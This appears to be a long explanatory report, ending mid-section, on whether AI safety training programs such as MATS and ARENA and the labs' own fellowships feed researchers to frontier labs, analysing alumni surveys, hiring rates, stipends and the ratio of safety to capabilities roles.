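# Do AI safety training programs like MATS feed talent to frontier labs?

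## How a training program can lead to a job at a frontier lab

AI safety training programs are fellowships and bootcamps that prepare people to study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They run for a few weeks or months, and many receive philanthropic money. Some alumni go on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are called frontier labs because they build the most capable AI models. These labs employ safety researchers but also compete to make their models more powerful, so people who worry about AI disagree over whether a program does good by sending the labs staff.

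MATS, which began in late 2021, is a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. Each fellow works full-time for about 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor, typically an established researcher at a lab, a nonprofit or a government institute. According to MATS (2026), the mentor and fellow settle the project's scope early on, the fellow writes a research plan, and fellows present posters to people from the field at the end. A research manager on MATS's staff also helps each fellow with stalled projects, conference submissions and career decisions.

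MATS is free for fellows. It offers each fellow in the cohort starting in January 2027 a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing, food and travel. The summer 2026 cohort got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply to continue for another six to 12 months, for which MATS currently pays a stipend of $7,680 a month.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is closer to a course. It brings about 30 people at a time to London for four or five weeks, mostly to work through programming exercises in pairs. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week on transformers (the architecture behind language models) and how to interpret a model's internal computations, a week on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, and a week on building tests of what models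 can do. They spend the last week on a small research project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and meals. Some alumni go on to MATS, so a person can pass through both programs before reaching a lab.

Both are hard to get into. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to the forum discussion *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The 4.3% figure counts everyone who submitted the first form. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd recommended the 7% figure to applicants. The median fellow is 27, about a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already hold a PhD.

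ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous round. It made 30 or 35 offers (one report gives both figures), so five or six percent of applicants got one. Besides technical skill, ARENA selects for how likely applicants are to pursue safety work rather than general AI development, because the skills it teaches are useful for both.

### What "feed" can mean

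The claim that these programs feed the labs could mean that many alumni take jobs there, but even that number is hard to determine. When MATS invited applications for its ninth cohort, it counted more than 200 alumni across a group of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several nonprofits. That total doesn't show how many were at the labs.

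The claim that these programs feed talent to frontier labs could also be about what alumni do once they arrive. A safety role has the stated purpose of making AI systems safer or measuring their dangers. A capabilities role, such as a job in pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), mainly makes the systems more powerful. You can't tell which kind of job somebody has from the employer's name alone, and some jobs don't fit clearly into either category. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that all safety work is fundamentally capabilities work. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed to steer models. It also made the models far more useful, which increased demand for stronger ones.

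Saying that a program feeds talent to labs could also mean that it causes people to get jobs there. That depends on what the same people would have done without the program. For example, six participants finished ARENA's 2026 course with full-time safety jobs about to start, but all six had those offers before the course began. They count as placements because they took jobs after a program, but the course did not get them those jobs.

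MATS's account of how it picks people raises the same doubt. In a report for MATS based on 31 interviews in 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues pointed out that a researcher needs years to become useful, while the main program then lasted ten weeks. Success therefore depends heavily on picking the right people, and the team found it more reliable to take applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". Kidd similarly said that MATS's main job with its most gifted alumni was to get out of their way. Such people might well have reached a lab on their own. Others may have needed the program to get the last tenth of the way, and an acceptance rate doesn't show how many alumni belong to each group.

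### The route from MATS to a lab

Kidd was one of about five people in the 2021 pilot and joined the staff right after it. His interview with Nathan Labenz gives the fullest account of how the steps fit together, but Labenz was a friendly host who has donated to MATS, and MATS sponsors his podcast.

The path to a lab job starts with the mentors, many of whom work at labs. MATS asks a committee of 20 to 40 researchers and heads of organizations to rate mentor applicants. Kidd named mentors including Ethan Perez and Sam Marks of Anthropic and several researchers at Google DeepMind. Anthropic lists Perez as the leader of its Alignment Science team, so a fellow who works under him has three months to show their work to the leader of a lab's safety team.

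MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes how fellows work with Anthropic researchers in the "Anthropic stream" (a stream is a group of projects under one or more mentors). The researchers pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week and submit their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the researcher who pitched it is the primary mentor, who makes the main decisions on the project and meets the fellow weekly. This gives a potential future colleague a whole research project's worth of evidence about the fellow, compared with the few hours an employer gets from an ordinary job interview.

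Admission to MATS already looks much like hiring. Kidd described selecting fellows as something like a service to mentors. A mentor who does not want to read résumés can set a problem instead, and MATS will find contractors or build an automated process for the first pass of grading. For Neel Nanda's stream at Google DeepMind, applicants spend about ten hours on a small interpretability project of their own, with AI tools allowed, and then present their findings. Kidd likes this kind of test best because it is closest to the actual research. When a tailored test is too much trouble to run, MATS uses résumés and standard coding tests, which he conceded are less specific than ideal.

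The current process has a similar structure. MATS begins with a general application, which includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track who pass it then take one or two assessments of their technical skill and research taste. The coding assessment lasts three to five hours. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often add interviews and work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

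MATS has also studied whom the labs want to hire. Lab staff told yams and colleagues that they wanted experienced "iterators", the study's term for empirical researchers who run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. The labs' safety teams had a backlog of experiments and a very high bar for software skills. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, most of the researchers MATS has placed are iterators.

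Kidd warned that fellows who leave without a strong piece of work have a good line on their résumé but, in many cases, still no job. Hiring managers want to see a finished output with the person's name on it, usually a paper. Twelve weeks is a short time to produce one, so the extension gives fellows more time. Kidd said about 75% of fellows go on to it. (The "more than 80%" in MATS's latest call for applicants is the success rate among those who apply to extend.) In an account of its spring 2024 extension, MATS described the purpose as turning findings into publications, building professional connections and bridging the gap to the next job. In the Anthropic stream, fellows frequently get funding and mentorship to finish their project, and the usual result is a paper with the fellow as first or co-first author.

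The mentor can then vouch for the fellow. Kidd said that candidates need references from trusted people, as well as published work and technical skill, and that it is very hard to get ahead without them. A reference from a senior researcher at the hiring lab who has watched the candidate work for months presumably carries more weight than most. There are no published figures on how many lab offers went to fellows whose mentor worked at that lab.

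A training program can lead to a lab job only if the labs are hiring. In January 2026 Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. Each new hire needs a manager, so fast-growing teams want recruits who can soon lead others. Kidd recalled someone on the Anthropic team with 18 direct reports. Hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and the need to hire but cannot find enough people who meet their standard. This helps explain why aspiring researchers complain of too few jobs while employers complain of too few candidates. Competition is also increasing, as Kidd cited an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40 to 70%.

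The same route can also lead to jobs outside the labs. Mentors at Redwood Research, METR and other nonprofits take fellows through the same steps, and MATS does not employ its fellows or commit them to any employer. MATS says people in its Anthropic stream "often end up" at organizations where they can do safety research long term, but it doesn't say how often. Of the three examples it gives, two are frontier labs (Anthropic and OpenAI) and the third is Redwood.

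Since the interview, MATS has added more direct help with finding jobs. It now runs a residency of six to 24 months, part of which is for established academics who want to move into safety work. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists a "Placement Desk" among the residency's features, with career development, tracking of openings and referral letters. MATS's *How it works* adds that the desk connects residents with relevant employers. Mentors in the fellowship have given this kind of help informally, and the residency now offers it as an explicit service.

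### What the labs pay

Pay also draws people toward the labs. Kidd, who said he had no private data, estimated that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab could expect around $350,000 a year. He would bet that people at mid-level and above make over $1 million, including those on safety teams. In his view, safety staff at the labs are paid no less than their colleagues, but people at nonprofits earn less because nonprofits have no equity to offer. Nonprofit pay also varies widely. He believed that METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, pays upwards of $300,000 for most roles, and he estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI make roughly $100,000 to $170,000, perhaps more by now.

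Anthropic offered the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for a residency whose applications closed in November 2026. The residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, so its pay does not show what a junior recruit earns. Still, a MATS fellow's stipend of $6,400 a month comes to $76,800 over a year, before housing and meals, and fellows weighing job offers at the end of the program will notice the difference.

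### Why philanthropists pay for the training

Donors pay a good part of the cost of finding and training these people, even though the labs that want them have so much money. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until recently, has a team for capacity building, which means bringing more people or organizations into a field. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. MATS is among its biggest grantees, but the total also covers career advice, university groups, conferences and shared offices, so only part of it went to research training.

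The argument for this spending is about leverage. Suppose that, instead of working on a safety problem for a few weeks, a researcher persuades an equally talented friend to make a career of such problems. The friend then contributes decades of work, nearly doubling what the researcher achieves in a lifetime. By the same reasoning, a program that does this for a hundred people a year looks like a bargain. The argument assumes that the friend would not have entered the field anyway and that the friend's work is worth having. Both assumptions matter to a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe, because a job placement does not in itself serve that aim.

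Coefficient Giving has some evidence that programs change careers. In 2023 it surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI labs, and asked them to list the four most important influences on their career. Sixty percent named a program or organization that the capacity-building team was funding, a high share for an unprompted question. But the survey went to people who were already in or near the field, and their own sense of what brought them there is weak evidence about what they would have done otherwise.

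## What MATS reports about where its alumni work

According to MATS's published figures, between 75 and 80% of its alumni work on AI safety, but these figures cover different groups of people at different dates. It is much harder to find out how many alumni hold capabilities roles, or how many work at frontier labs.

### The 2024 survey

The most detailed account is an analysis that MATS first posted in September 2024. Earlier that year, MATS had surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46%, answered, which implies a total of about 157 alumni.

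Asked about their current work, 49% of the 72 respondents (35 people) chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control". Another 29% (21 people) said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS's headline figure of 78% combines these two groups. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". The other 15 or so were doing something else. For example, one was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time.

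The 49% includes interns, so it overstates how many alumni had found a lasting job. Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. This means at most 25 of the 72 respondents had accepted one. One respondent working independently had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

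MATS also published how alumni in the capabilities category described their jobs. It lists three descriptions, although the 1.4% figure suggests there should be only one. Two mention pretraining at Anthropic ("Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and "Pretraining team at Anthropic"). The third person was working on startups meant to boost AI safety, at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First.

MATS explained the mismatch in an erratum. The list originally had five people, and MATS removed two who had finished the program too late for the report's scope. Of the remaining three, two first completed the survey in September 2024. MATS left those two out of its statistics but kept them on the list for transparency.

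If nobody else answered late, including those two late answers raises the capabilities share from one in 72 to three in 74, or about 4%. The ratio of safety to capabilities roles drops from 56:1 to about 19:1, even with every independent researcher counted as safety. The categories are also rough, because alumni chose their own. Somebody who does both alignment and pretraining could reasonably have picked either, and the person at the incubator sounds closer to safety work than to capabilities.

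### What happened after the spring 2024 extension

A smaller follow-up suggests a weaker job market at the time. About five months after MATS's April to July 2024 extension ended, 18 of its 36 fellows answered a survey or gave an interview. Eleven of those 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. MATS reported this as 61% of its "scholars", its older word for fellows, although half of the 36 hadn't answered.

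A third of the respondents were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing PhDs. MATS counted only one person (6%) as working at a technical safety organization. Three people had no paid work, which MATS considered partly a failure of its support for departing fellows.

Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, and several had tried. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and succeeded, though one person did join a lab in a technical role outside safety. Eighteen people are too few to give a reliable rate, but at the end of 2024 even fellows who had spent about half a year in the program were having trouble getting onto the labs' safety teams.

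### How 80% became the headline

In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 446 people had been through the fellowship, that 80% had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and that he thought about 98% had work of some kind. He added that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants, so "permanent" is too strong a word for some of these jobs. The comparable figure from 2024 is the 78%, which also counted both employees and independent researchers. Comparing the 80% with the 49% would suggest a large improvement in hiring that the figures don't support.

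The 80% may not apply to all 446 people either. When MATS advertised its ninth cohort in 2025, it gave this share only for alumni "who graduated before 2025". MATS kept that limit in a mailing-list announcement for the summer 2026 cohort. But in a forum post advertising the same cohort, MATS gave the total of 446 and then wrote, without the limit, that about 80% of alumni worked in safety or security. Kidd seems to have omitted the limit too. The limit is reasonable, since new alumni need time to find work, but it means the 80% leaves out everyone who finished in 2025.

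MATS's web page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* has the newest figures. In September 2026, it reported 631 participants in total and 75% of alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The share may be lower than in earlier counts because it includes recent fellows still looking for work, or because MATS now describes the field differently. MATS doesn't explain the change or how it collected the data.

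The same page lists two dozen employers, starting with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI. MATS hasn't published how many alumni each one hired or for what roles, so outsiders can't calculate from its figures what share of alumni work at frontier labs.

### Eight safety roles for every capabilities role

The best clue to how many alumni work in capabilities roles is one sentence in a forum comment from March 2026. In a discussion about whether capacity building ends up speeding AI development, the commenter wrote that, according to MATS's "longitudinal" career data, alumni held eight safety roles for every capabilities role.

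The commenter was very probably Kidd, because the comment refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate of how many capabilities hires one safety hire can offset. Another participant had just raised that question by citing Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. That participant had calculated from the 2024 survey that MATS sent three people into capabilities for every 100 it sent into safety. A ratio of 8 to 1 means 12.5 for every 100, about four times as many.

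This number deserves some weight because an insider had little reason to exaggerate it. But the comment doesn't include the date of the data, the number of people, or definitions of the two kinds of role.

The ratio and Kidd's 80% may not describe the same people. If they did, an eighth of 80%, or 10%, of alumni would hold capabilities roles, which is about 45 of the 446. If 98% have work, that would leave 8% in other jobs, including ordinary academic and industry work. That is surprisingly low, given that about a fifth of the respondents in 2024 were in neither safety nor capabilities.

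The number would be smaller if the 80% applies only to people who finished before 2025. The first four programs had about 157 alumni and the winter 2023–24 program had 63 fellows, so adding the summer 2024 cohort brings that group above 220. It is probably below 350, because the 446 presumably includes the 98 fellows of summer 2025. Ten percent of the group would be between 22 and 35 people.

The ratio might also cover only people with an employer. If a quarter of the 80% were independent researchers (a hypothetical share), then 60% of alumni would be employed in safety and 7.5%, or about 33 of 446, in capabilities.

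None of these estimates shows how many people MATS moved into capabilities work. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done without the program, 21% mentioned working at a tech company on something other than alignment. Some alumni who now build more powerful models were probably heading for that kind of job anyway.

### Why 1.4% and 10% could both be honest figures

The gap is too large to be due to chance. If 10% of the roughly 157 early alumni had held capabilities roles and the 72 respondents were a random sample, the chance of at most one respondent having held such a role would be less than 1 in 1,000.

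But the people who answered weren't a random sample. Alumni who have left safety work have less reason to fill in a safety program's survey, and some may not want to tell the program that they joined a pretraining team. The erratum fits this explanation, since two of the three people in the capabilities category answered only in September. Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a rough guide to people who never respond, which suggests the missing alumni could be quite different from the 72. Still, response bias would have to be severe to account for the whole gap. If the true share was 10%, about 15 of the roughly 85 people who didn't answer, or more than one in six, were in capabilities roles.

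MATS has also changed since those first four programs. If 1.4 to 4% of their alumni really went into capabilities, about one in seven of the later fellows would have to have done the same for the total to reach 45. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that MATS was increasingly connecting people to machine-learning jobs, and that half of the fellows couldn't explain at the end of a program why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought the second claim was wrong. He agreed, however, that more and more mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, generally in machine learning, and he considered this a good thing. People with those skills are easier for a capabilities team to hire, though neither Kidd nor the critic said how many had joined one.

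People also change jobs after a survey closes. Johannes Treutlein was a MATS fellow in summer 2022, then started a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic on stress-testing alignment since 2024. He took a safety role, but alumni who go into capabilities work could do so after a similar delay. A survey in early 2024 would have missed anyone who joined a lab during the two years of fast hiring that followed.

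Finally, the two figures may use different definitions. In 2024, alumni chose their own category. If MATS staff later sorted people by job title or team, they may have counted some lab employees as working on capabilities when those employees would call their own work safety. The reverse could also have happened, which would make the 8 to 1 ratio too favorable.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of response bias, later cohorts and later job moves, but the published data can't separate them. The two late answers already made the 1.4% figure doubtful when MATS published it, and it is a poor guide to where alumni work in 2026. Ten percent is a better guess, but it relies on one sentence in a comment and on an 80% figure whose denominator is unclear.

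### The 2025 survey and its "frontier lab" column

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. A long analysis of how MATS selects fellows, dated May 10, 2026, uses these responses (MATS, 2026). The analysis is unsigned, but it evidently came from inside MATS, because it draws on application files and mentors' evaluations of fellows and was written to design the selection process for autumn 2026.

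In its section on alumni, MATS includes a table of 106 respondents, grouped by their latest cohort. The "frontier lab" column ranges from 50% to 100% across cohorts and totals 86 people, or 81% of respondents. If this meant that four in five alumni worked at a frontier lab, it would settle whether MATS feeds talent to the labs.

The "frontier lab" column can't mean that. Another column in the same table lists 83 to 100% of each cohort at an "AI safety org", so at least 81 of the 106 people must be in both columns, and MATS doesn't define either one. The "frontier lab" column also includes all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1. By MATS's numbering, 8.1 is the extension that followed the summer 2025 program, so they were still fellows, or about to continue as fellows, when the survey went out. The column may include people whose mentors worked at labs, or it may contain an error.

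Even a well-defined column would have been hard to interpret. If the survey went to all 446 alumni, only about 28% answered, a lower rate than in 2024. MATS warned in the analysis that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and recommended treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. The survey could still overstate or understate the share of alumni working at labs, because those proud of a new job on a lab's safety team may be keener to answer than those on a pretraining team.

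When asked what they got from MATS, 32 survey respondents cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from staff. MATS doesn't report how many people answered this question, so we can't convert these counts to percentages.

MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports in its summary that alumni mostly credit connections and stronger résumés, not skills. Skills are at the top of its table, though, so the summary makes sense only if you add the résumé, connections and reference answers together. In the 2024 survey, too, when respondents described how MATS had helped them through hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize.

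All of this is the alumni's own opinion of what helped them, but the 21 mentions of a mentor's reference suggest that mentors do help some fellows get jobs.

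## What ARENA, other fellowships and the labs' own programs show

Nearly everyone who finishes ARENA answers its survey, so its outcome reports don't have the main weakness of MATS's alumni surveys. But ARENA surveys participants on the last day of the course, when few have had time to find a job, so most answers are about what they hope to do next.

### What participants plan on the last day of ARENA

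Twenty-six people finished ARENA 8.0 in June 2026. Six of them had agreed to take safety jobs before the course. ARENA counted another six in a hiring process for a safety role, eight applying for one and five planning to apply. The last participant was headed for an adjacent field, the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

Two of the six hiring processes came about because the participants were at ARENA or in the London office where it takes place. ARENA called these two people "counterfactual placements", though neither had a confirmed job yet. The office, the London Initiative for Safe AI, also houses researchers and other fellowships, and participants often said they learned the most about the field during shared meals there.

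The previous course, ARENA 7.0, ended in February 2026 with 29 participants. ARENA listed no confirmed full-time jobs among them. Four were in hiring processes, one of them because of the course, and 24 were applying for safety roles or planning to (the same report later gives 25). One worked on alignment part-time and didn't plan to go full-time. Across both 2026 courses, ARENA credited its teaching with three hiring processes among 55 participants.

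The two courses in 2025 look much the same.

| Course | Participants | Confirmed offers | In a hiring process, applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 8 | 19 |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | none listed | 28 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 6 | 19 |

Altogether, 18 of 110 participants had an offer by the last day. At least 11 of them, all six at ARENA 8.0 and most of the eight at ARENA 5.0, had their offers before the course began. ARENA said the eight participants at 5.0 were mainly going to be research scientists or doctoral students, so some of these offers were PhD places.

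None of these categories identifies an employer, so applicants to Anthropic's alignment team and applicants to a small nonprofit both count as applying for safety roles. ARENA doesn't seem to have published a later count of where its alumni work. The closest thing is a sentence in its call for applicants to the January 2026 course. In it, ARENA (2025) named no frontier lab but wrote that alumni had gone on to MATS and two other fellowships, LASR and Pivotal, and had become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

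At least one alumna had reached a lab by then. Liza Tennant took the course in spring 2025 and returned in September as a guest speaker from Google DeepMind. She is a poor example of what the course can do for a beginner, though, because she came to ARENA from a PhD at UCL and gave a guest lecture on reinforcement learning to her own cohort.

ARENA has other ties to Google DeepMind. Its founder, Callum McDougall, works on the lab's interpretability team and still writes course material, and his colleagues have given talks in the interpretability week. In 2026, however, people from Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute and MATS gave the careers talks, rather than people from the frontier labs.

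### Choosing people who will stay in safety

ARENA teaches "skills applicable to both" safety and ordinary AI development, but in all four courses its first selection criterion was how likely applicants were to choose safety work, and its second was technical aptitude.

The reinforcement learning week shows why ARENA needs the first criterion. Participants build agents with proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm, and use human feedback to train a language model. Since ARENA 8.0, they have also learned reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. Alignment researchers need to understand these methods, but labs also use them to make models better at mathematics and programming. ARENA 8.0 participants' confidence in building an agent with proximal policy optimization rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of 10, the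 largest rise for any specific task.

ARENA looks for people already interested in safety by advertising in fairly narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list. It then screens applicants with a coding test and interviews. Neither 2026 report explains how ARENA judges whether an applicant will stick with safety. By the end of ARENA 8.0, participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them had risen from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten. That is encouraging, but they were answering the organization that had just housed and taught them, and most had no competing job offers to consider. A last-day survey also can't show whether they will stay in safety if a capabilities team offers them a job months later.

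Participants in ARENA 8.0 also estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, so the five-week course saved them a little over a month. By that measure, ARENA mostly speeds people up. One participant thought the main benefit was instead having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. If many others are like that participant, the course may bring in people who would otherwise have given up, but ARENA has no comparison group to test this.

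### Where the alumni of nine fellowships went

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships. Clay went through their profiles instead of surveying them, so people who had lost interest in safety couldn't drop out of his data by not responding. MATS is the largest program, with 218 people, followed by GovAI, a fellowship in AI governance, with 118. The others are ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. ARENA isn't included because Clay chose fellowships he thought could lead directly to a job.

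He found in a preliminary analysis that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. When a commenter asked how many worked at frontier labs, and in which roles, he gave an estimate from the previous summer of 4.5%, or about 30 people. But this excluded anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team.

The 4.5% covers only fellows who work at frontier labs outside the safety teams, so the total share at frontier labs must be higher if any fellows joined safety teams. The figure also doesn't measure the share in capabilities roles, because a lab employee outside the safety teams could be training the next model or could be working on policy or computer security. It also leaves out alumni who build more powerful AI at startups.

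Clay said he had produced the results very quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own subjective judgment of who worked in AI safety. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and was, in his words, "eyeballing it a bit". He described the findings as directional and offered to look into the lab figure again. The 647 include people who were still in a fellowship, and leaving them out would probably raise the percentage.

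The average also mixes very different programs. GovAI and Talos train people for policy work and Tarbell trains journalists, while most MATS fellows do the kind of technical research that labs hire for. If the 30 people were spread evenly across the dataset, about ten would be from MATS. If all 30 were from MATS, they would make up 14% of its fellows in the dataset. Clay hasn't published the split, so his estimate is consistent with either a small or a fairly large flow from MATS into lab jobs outside safety. We therefore can't use it to check the March 2026 comment's ratio of eight safety roles to one capabilities role.

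Clay's sample of MATS is also incomplete. By January 2026 MATS counted 446 people, about twice as many as he had. If people with prominent lab jobs are easier to find, the sample would overstate their share, but people on confidential projects may be harder to find.

Even a complete count of where alumni work wouldn't show what they would have done without the program. One commenter on Clay's post pointed out that a program might, on balance, be moving people toward safety or away from it, and that employment shares can't show which. Clay had no solution to this problem yet and was looking for collaborators to work on it.

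### How a bootcamp can lead to a lab indirectly

Clay's data are more useful for showing how people move between programs. He found seven people who had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. More had moved between MATS and two part-time research programs, SPAR (13 people) and AI Safety Camp (nine).

These seven people show how a bootcamp can matter to labs that rarely hire from it directly, since some of its alumni may later work under a lab mentor at MATS. A count of where people went straight after ARENA would miss this route. ARENA's contribution might still be small, because the seven are only 3% of the MATS fellows in the dataset, and nobody has published how many of the seven reached a lab.

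Clay counted links in both directions, so some of the seven may have done MATS before ARENA. Eight of the 26 people at ARENA 8.0 came from safety work or fellowships, including some who had recently finished another program and wanted stronger machine-learning skills.

Across all nine fellowships, 12% of people had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did one afterward. MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before (15%) than after (7%), while ERA fellows were more likely to do one after (20%) than before (10%). Clay thought it wasn't very efficient for so many people to take a second fellowship. A commenter disagreed, arguing that fellowships provide mentorship and money for a career change, and that some people need three months to make that change while others need six.

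This overlap means you can't add up the programs' outcome figures. Someone who did SPAR, ARENA and MATS before joining Anthropic could appear as a success in all three programs' figures.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Labs also run their own fellowships, so fellows train with a potential employer. Anthropic began with a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people in early 2025. By autumn 2026, it had taken more than 200 fellows and shortened the program to four months. Fellows choose among projects pitched by Anthropic's researchers and aim to produce a public result, such as a paper. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship.

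Anthropic's program pays much more than MATS. Its posting for cohorts starting from July 2026 offered $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend for MATS's January 2027 cohort comes to $1,600 a week, though MATS also provides housing, food and travel.

Anthropic, unlike MATS, publishes what share of its fellows it hires. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. At that rate, 200 fellows would yield about 70 hires, but the true number is probably lower because some of the 200 hadn't finished yet. Anthropic says it has also helped "many more" fellows get safety jobs at other organizations, but gives no number.

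In an earlier posting, online in January 2026, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer. By June the figure was 25 to 50%, evidently because cohorts varied. The move from 40 to 35% doesn't show a decline, because the figures measure different things. The earlier ones count offers for any full-time role, including any that fellows turned down, while the latest counts only fellows who joined and work on safety. The number of people hired has clearly grown, since 40% of the 15 fellows in the pilot would have been six hires.

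Some fellows were probably strong enough for Anthropic to hire directly, and for them the fellowship was a long, well-paid trial. The selection process resembles that for a job, with a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and Anthropic looks for people interested in a full-time role there. But it doesn't require a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The fellowship has probably changed some careers too, since a physicist with no record in AI would have had a harder time getting through ordinary hiring.

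### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's program is too new to have results. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot for external researchers, running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors from OpenAI and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems. They have to produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

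OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the cohort size, the stipend amount, a promise of jobs or a target for hiring fellows. The first cohort hasn't finished, so there is no hiring rate yet.

It is also unclear what kind of team a successful fellow would join. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, which were set up to prepare for much more powerful AI. OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that February. The Next Web saw the fellowship as a way to direct outside researchers toward safety without rebuilding the internal teams. OpenAI promises fellows mentors, so it evidently still employs people who can supervise such research, but the fellowship may be more of a research grant than a recruiting channel.

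### Independent programs and lab programs as recruiting channels

Anthropic's own fellowship is the best-documented route from a training program into a frontier lab, partly because the other programs measure something else. Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort of its Astra Fellowship, an independent five-month program in Berkeley, now work full-time in AI safety. This is more than twice Anthropic's 35%, but it includes jobs at any employer in the field, such as METR, while Anthropic's figure counts only fellows who joined Anthropic.

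Fellows in an independent program like MATS can pick a mentor outside the labs and aren't tied to any one employer's research priorities. That is an advantage for donors who want to support safety research outside the labs. A fellow at Anthropic can apply elsewhere too, but has spent four months working on the company's priorities with its staff, who are well placed to make an offer. This makes a lab's own program a much more direct way to hire.

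The distinction between outside fellowships and the labs' own programs is less clear in practice, because the same organizations are involved in both. Constellation runs Astra and is also Anthropic's recruiting partner. It manages applications and interviews for the Anthropic fellowship and runs the fellows' workspace in Berkeley. OpenAI's fellows can also work at Constellation. In one MATS stream, Anthropic researchers supervise the projects.

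Anthropic's fellowship also now trains people for work beyond safety. It covers AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. Reinforcement learning fellows might build training environments for safety-related tasks, or environments that improve Claude's capabilities in a field they know well. Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic itself supports those on projects it calls "capabilities-focused".

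Applicants state which area they prefer, but by default Anthropic considers them for all five. In the posting for cohorts from July 2026, all five areas shared one application portal, though Anthropic said it was working on separate applications for safety and capabilities projects. Until it separates them, Anthropic may also consider people who apply to do safety research for projects that make Claude more capable.

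## Does a job at a frontier lab count as safety impact?

In May 2023, Kidd responded to critics who thought programs like MATS were speeding up AI by training people who would end up in capabilities work. He argued first that MATS added few people to the AI workforce. The median fellow at the time was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors mostly chose applicants who already worked on AI, and Kidd believed most of them would have stayed in the field without MATS.

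That may be true, but MATS could still change where people work. Someone who would have worked in machine learning anyway might have spent a career at a university without working on the most powerful models. If MATS helps that person join a lab's pretraining team, the number of AI researchers stays the same but the lab's work speeds up.

Kidd's second argument was that MATS put off people who weren't committed to safety. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and on forums, job boards and Slack workspaces devoted to AI safety. It paid much less than an industry internship, asked applicants hard questions about safety, and required the background knowledge of an introductory safety course. The stipend is still far below a lab salary, but MATS seems to have removed at least one of the other barriers. Simon Lermen, a fellow in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025, recalled having to take an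 online safety course before the first program but not before the second.

### How many capabilities hires one safety hire can offset

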